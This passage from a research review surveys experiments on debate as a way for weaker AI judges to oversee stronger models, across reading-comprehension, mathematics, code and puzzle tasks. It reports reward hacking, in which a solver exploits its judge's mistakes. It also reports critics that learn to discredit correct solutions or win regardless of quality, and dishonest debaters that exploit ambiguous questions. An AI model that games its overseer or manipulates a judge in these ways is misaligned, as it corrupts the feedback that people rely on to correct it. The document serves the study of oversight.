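In the first version, the judge assesses two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the researchers average the results. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in answer A after hearing the consultant for A, and 70% confident in answer B after hearing the consultant for B. The second verdict implies 30% confidence in A, so the average for A is 55%. If the judge trusts everyone too much, averaging largely cancels the two errors. In the second version, called double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side and gives a single verdict, but the consultants still never see each other's arguments.

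| What the judge assesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultancy | 68% |
| Two consultancies, averaged | 72% |
| Two consultancies, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven points of debate's nine-point lead over ordinary consultancy. Rebuttal accounts for at most the other two, and even those may come from a difference in training, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. Debates with only one turn, in which nobody could reply to anything, led to the same accuracy as debates with two. The best-of-N experiments also suggest that rebuttal adds little, since the AI judge was most accurate after one or two rounds and further rounds made weaker judges less accurate.

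This fits poorly with the original theory, in which a lie fails because the opponent can refute it. On QuALITY, debate seems to help mostly by letting the supervisor compare evidence, since the correct side usually has more to quote. A supervisor could get that benefit without a debate by asking for the best case for each answer. This conclusion is limited because the debater was a small model that may have been bad at rebuttal, and because one good quote can often settle a question about a story, which leaves little to refute. Refutation should matter more when each step of an argument looks sound and someone has to find the flaw.

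### Training on mathematics

Mathematics is closer to that case, and by 2026 researchers were training much more capable debaters on it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human raters in RLHF. The danger is reward hacking, where a model earns higher scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

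Their solver, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a solution to a competition problem. In the debate condition, a copy of the same model then writes a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges eight times whether the answer is right. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic learn from these rewards, while the judge stays fixed. Unlike in the QuALITY debates, the solver chooses its own answer, everyone sees the same problem, and the main measure is how often the trained solver is right. The researchers check this against an answer key that they keep out of training.

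With the judge alone, the solver's scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the answer key. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability. Where no answer key exists, developers can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall, so they need a method that keeps its accuracy if they train for too long.

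The comparison has some weaknesses. It pools four debate runs and three runs with the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is too high, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They also trained the debate models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, with only about half of each batch going to the solver. Slower training could explain part of the delay before the judge's performance declined.

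Their results on rebuttal are more favourable to the original theory than those of Arnesen and colleagues. With the normal judge, letting the solver answer the critique brought no benefit. But when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals may therefore help mainly when the judge can't check the solution alone.

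Debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every time, regardless of the solution's quality. Stable results required a limit of 50 to 150 words per critique. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce such exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. They cite a concurrent project on easier mathematics problems, in which debate training made the solver more accurate but the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the critic had learned to discredit correct solutions. That project's published results came from a single run of each protocol.

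How much a manipulative critic matters depends on what the debate is for. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they plan to deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, so a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as the solver improves. They still count the critic's behaviour among the main problems to fix, because a limit that prevents manipulation may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. A manipulative critic is a more direct failure when someone wants to read the debate and trust the verdict, as in the QuALITY experiments.

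It is also unclear whether the critic has to be trained. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N as a low-compute substitute for training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 solving 28 programming, proof and puzzle problems. Adding a critic generally led to more accurate solutions than selecting for the judge's approval alone. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small one. In preliminary experiments, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that untrained critics did no better than the judge alone, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. The results may differ because best-of-N leaves the solver unchanged, whereas a solver in training has thousands of steps to learn what a fixed critic misses.

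## Weak models judging strong ones: Google DeepMind's nine tasks

In the QuALITY experiments, the judge's main handicap was not having the text. This suits experimenters because even the strongest model available has to depend on the debaters when it judges. But a supervisor can have every relevant fact and still be unable to follow the reasoning. A verified quote can't settle a dispute about the reasoning, because the judge still has to work out which debater is right about a step in the argument.

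A capability gap is a setting in which everyone has the same information but the judge is the weaker reasoner. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue that future systems will probably surpass people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in knowledge, so tests of debate should include capability gaps. They also doubt that a real supervisor would have anything like the quote-checking software.

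Khan and colleagues had tried such tests, with poor results, before they settled on QuALITY. On nine of ten sets of questions, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone with the best of several prompting methods. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A weaker judge, Anthropic's Claude 2, did no better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, after reading GPT-4's debates. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments.

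The debaters conceded more readily on sets like MMLU than on QuALITY, because it was harder to make a persuasive case for a wrong answer. Such concessions should make judging easier, which makes the lack of any gain more discouraging. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 128 questions from each of nine sources and gave each question one right and one wrong answer.

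| Type of task | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY; BoolQ (questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA, with an expert's explanation of the answer as the hidden text |
| No hidden text | MMLU; TruthfulQA; GPQA; GSM8K (school mathematics, with short programs as answers); PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems) |
| Images, nothing hidden | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts. Debates lasted three rounds, with speeches of up to 150 words. For each speech, debaters chose the most persuasive of four drafts. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge questions that included images.

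Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, though Kenton and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the difference on image questions was statistically significant. They caution that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with direct answering is a harder test.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden text | Debate against direct answering, no hidden text |
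|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The results in the hidden-text column extend the QuALITY finding to other texts and models. Even on these tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text. Someone who can give a weak judge the source should therefore do that rather than hold a debate about it.

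The other column matters more for scalable oversight. There was no capability gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the debaters it judged, and Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. The most informative judges are therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. One result at p = 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence. On the image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11).

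The choice of wrong answers may have reduced the benefit of debate. For most multiple-choice questions, the team picked the wrong option at random, whereas experiments on QuALITY usually keep the most tempting one. A judge can often reject a random option without help, so a debate has less to add.

The mistakes also differed from those on QuALITY, where the honest debater had often chosen poor quotes. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, 12 on PrOntoQA and 12 on TruthfulQA. In PrOntoQA, the wrong answer is a chain of reasoning with "is" and "is not" swapped. Eleven of the 12 PrOntoQA failures came from the judge's errors in logic, even though the honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw. Six of the TruthfulQA failures involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater read in a way that suited its answer.

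### Extra rounds and stronger debaters

Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Neither did replacing best-of-four sampling with a single draft, although choosing among four drafts did seem to make the debater more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues call both results mildly negative for debate as a training method, because best-of-N is meant to approximate training and later rounds let debaters rebut each other. However, Khan and colleagues selected from 16 drafts, which is a much stronger form of selection.

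Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that works through the problem itself may disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

To measure persuasion, the team held one-round debates between five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-four, and computed Elo ratings. Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. On tasks without one, the debaters differed less in rating and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer also did not clearly grow with a debater's rating, although it had in the earlier study on QuALITY. That encouraging trend may therefore depend partly on the judge's need for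 quotes.

### When the expert chooses its side

In all these comparisons, the experimenters assigned the answers that the debaters and consultants defended. In March 2024 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger had proposed a different baseline, open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues tested it and their own variant, open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and an opponent argues for the other.

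The researchers reused existing transcripts. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then treated the consultant or debater who had defended the model's answer as having chosen it. The model's answers were right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

Judges sided with the expert's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. This made them more accurate when the expert was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. An illustration with invented judges shows the trade-off. Suppose the expert is right 84% of the time:

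accuracy = 0.84 × (share of right answers accepted) + 0.16 × (share of wrong answers caught)

| Illustrative judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy | Wrong answers approved, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears only the expert | 90% | 30% | 80% | 11% |
| Also hears an opponent | 80% | 60% | 77% | 6% |
| Always trusts the expert | 100% | 0% | 84% | 16% |

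The judge who hears an opponent is slightly less accurate than the one who doesn't, but approves just over half as many wrong answers. That could be a good trade if the verdicts are used as training rewards, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on questions with a hidden text. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

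When the study first appeared, Roger pointed out that weak judges of open consultancy scored lower than they would have if they had ignored the arguments and accepted whatever the expert chose. The last row of the illustration corresponds to this objection. Blind trust is hard to match when the expert is good. If the expert is right 84% of the time, a judge who rejects 10% of the right answers has to catch more than 52% of the wrong ones to do as well.

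Roger's comment led Kenton and colleagues to check their code, and they found a mistake. They had used the weak judge's direct answer, instead of the expert's, to decide which side the expert would have chosen. Correcting this raised the weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly what the expert would score alone, which was higher than their accuracy in open debate. The team still defended scoring the judge's verdict rather than the expert's answer, because the verdict is the feedback that the expert would receive in training.

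Roger largely accepted that reason. In his view, open consultancy is a way to find out what a model believes, so it can't be expected to catch the model's mistakes. He most wanted to see an experiment that trained a consultant to be as convincing as possible and let it choose its side. The consultant might keep arguing for what it thinks is true, or it might learn to pick whichever answer is easier to defend. Kenton and colleagues only prompted their models, so their results can't show which would happen.

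### Training the judge

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate partly because they suspected that their judges lacked practice at judging debates. Developers train and test models mostly on direct questions, and seldom on weighing two opposed arguments. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (George and colleagues, later in 2024) supports this explanation. George and colleagues trained two weak judges on 500 debates along with the correct answers. For comparison, they trained "blind" judges on the same questions and answers without the debates.

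The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. Another model selected the most plausible wrong answer, which made it harder for unaided judges to rule out. GPT-4o then argued both sides over three turns. On 1,000 new questions, the judges scored as follows.

| Judge | No debate | Debate | Debate with best-of-four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
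| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.3% | 79.8% |

Debate therefore added four to seven points in a setting where the debaters were more capable than the judge but no information was hidden from it. This gain required training the judge, since an untrained GPT-3.5 judge never beat the blind judge, whichever model debated. Training the judge on debates between models of mixed skill also failed, presumably because it learned to ignore the debates.

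GPT-4o mini reached 77.7% when it judged debates between copies of itself, so most of its improvement did not require a stronger debater. GPT-3.5, however, gained almost nothing from judging debates between copies of itself.

Roger's objection applies here as well. A slightly later version of GPT-4o, trained as a blind judge, scored 79.8% alone. The best weak judge with a debate only matched that, so someone who could trust GPT-4o would do just as well to ask it directly. Debate would have to be useful in cases where the stronger model can't be trusted, and George and colleagues did not test those. GPT-4o may also have argued poorly for wrong answers, as GPT-4 did in 2023. The method also requires questions with known answers, and a judge trained on those would have to cope with harder questions whose answers nobody knows.

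### A critic who may agree

In open debate, the opponent has to object even when the first debater is right, which may mislead a weak judge. Elasky and colleagues removed that obligation. A stronger model, the proposer, writes its own solution, and a copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

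The first tests used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from coloured grids and apply it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) then added competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* Most proposed solutions were correct, so a judge could look accurate by approving nearly everything. For this reason, the researchers relied mainly on macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two. A judge that approved every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378 out of 1.

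| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Macro-F1: solution only | Macro-F1: consultancy | Macro-F1: debate | Change in accuracy, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
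| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

Debate's lead in accuracy was statistically significant in five of the eight rows, all except gpt-oss on code and the smallest Qwen judge on both of its tasks. On the puzzles and code problems, where debate helped, its main effect was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions.

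The mathematics results are less impressive when compared with the "solution only" column. The gpt-oss judge did as well when it saw only the solution as it did after a debate. Its score fell when a consultant defended the solution, so debate's lead over consultancy in mathematics reflects the harm done by one-sided persuasion. All four clear improvements over the solution alone came from the more capable pairs.

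Elasky and colleagues conclude from the code and puzzle results that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed, the judges that benefited did some checking of their own in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, apparently because it relied on the critic's opinion instead.

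These conditions are plausible but hard to separate. Both held in three of the original five pairings and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell whether either would be enough alone. Later figures also cast doubt on how independently the judges were checking. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, roughly the share of cases it judged correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is natural, because critics tend to fail on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that much of the benefit probably comes from the judge accepting a capable critic's opinion without checking it.

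Rebuttals again added nothing measurable. In the pairs that benefited on code and puzzles, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first response gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique therefore gives nearly all of the benefit with less computation when the aim is to label a finished answer. This may not hold in training, where debaters can learn to use the extra rounds.

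A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections to the results. The first was that a judge can score higher on macro-F1 by splitting its verdicts more evenly, even if they are random. Elasky and colleagues responded with accuracy figures, which show that the gains are real but often smaller than the macro-F1 scores suggest. The second was that a critic who is free to agree makes this a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that the format is collaborative and plan to train models in both collaborative and adversarial versions. Their experiments give good evidence that an honest second opinion can help a competent judge, but they did not test a critic that was trying to deceive the judge.
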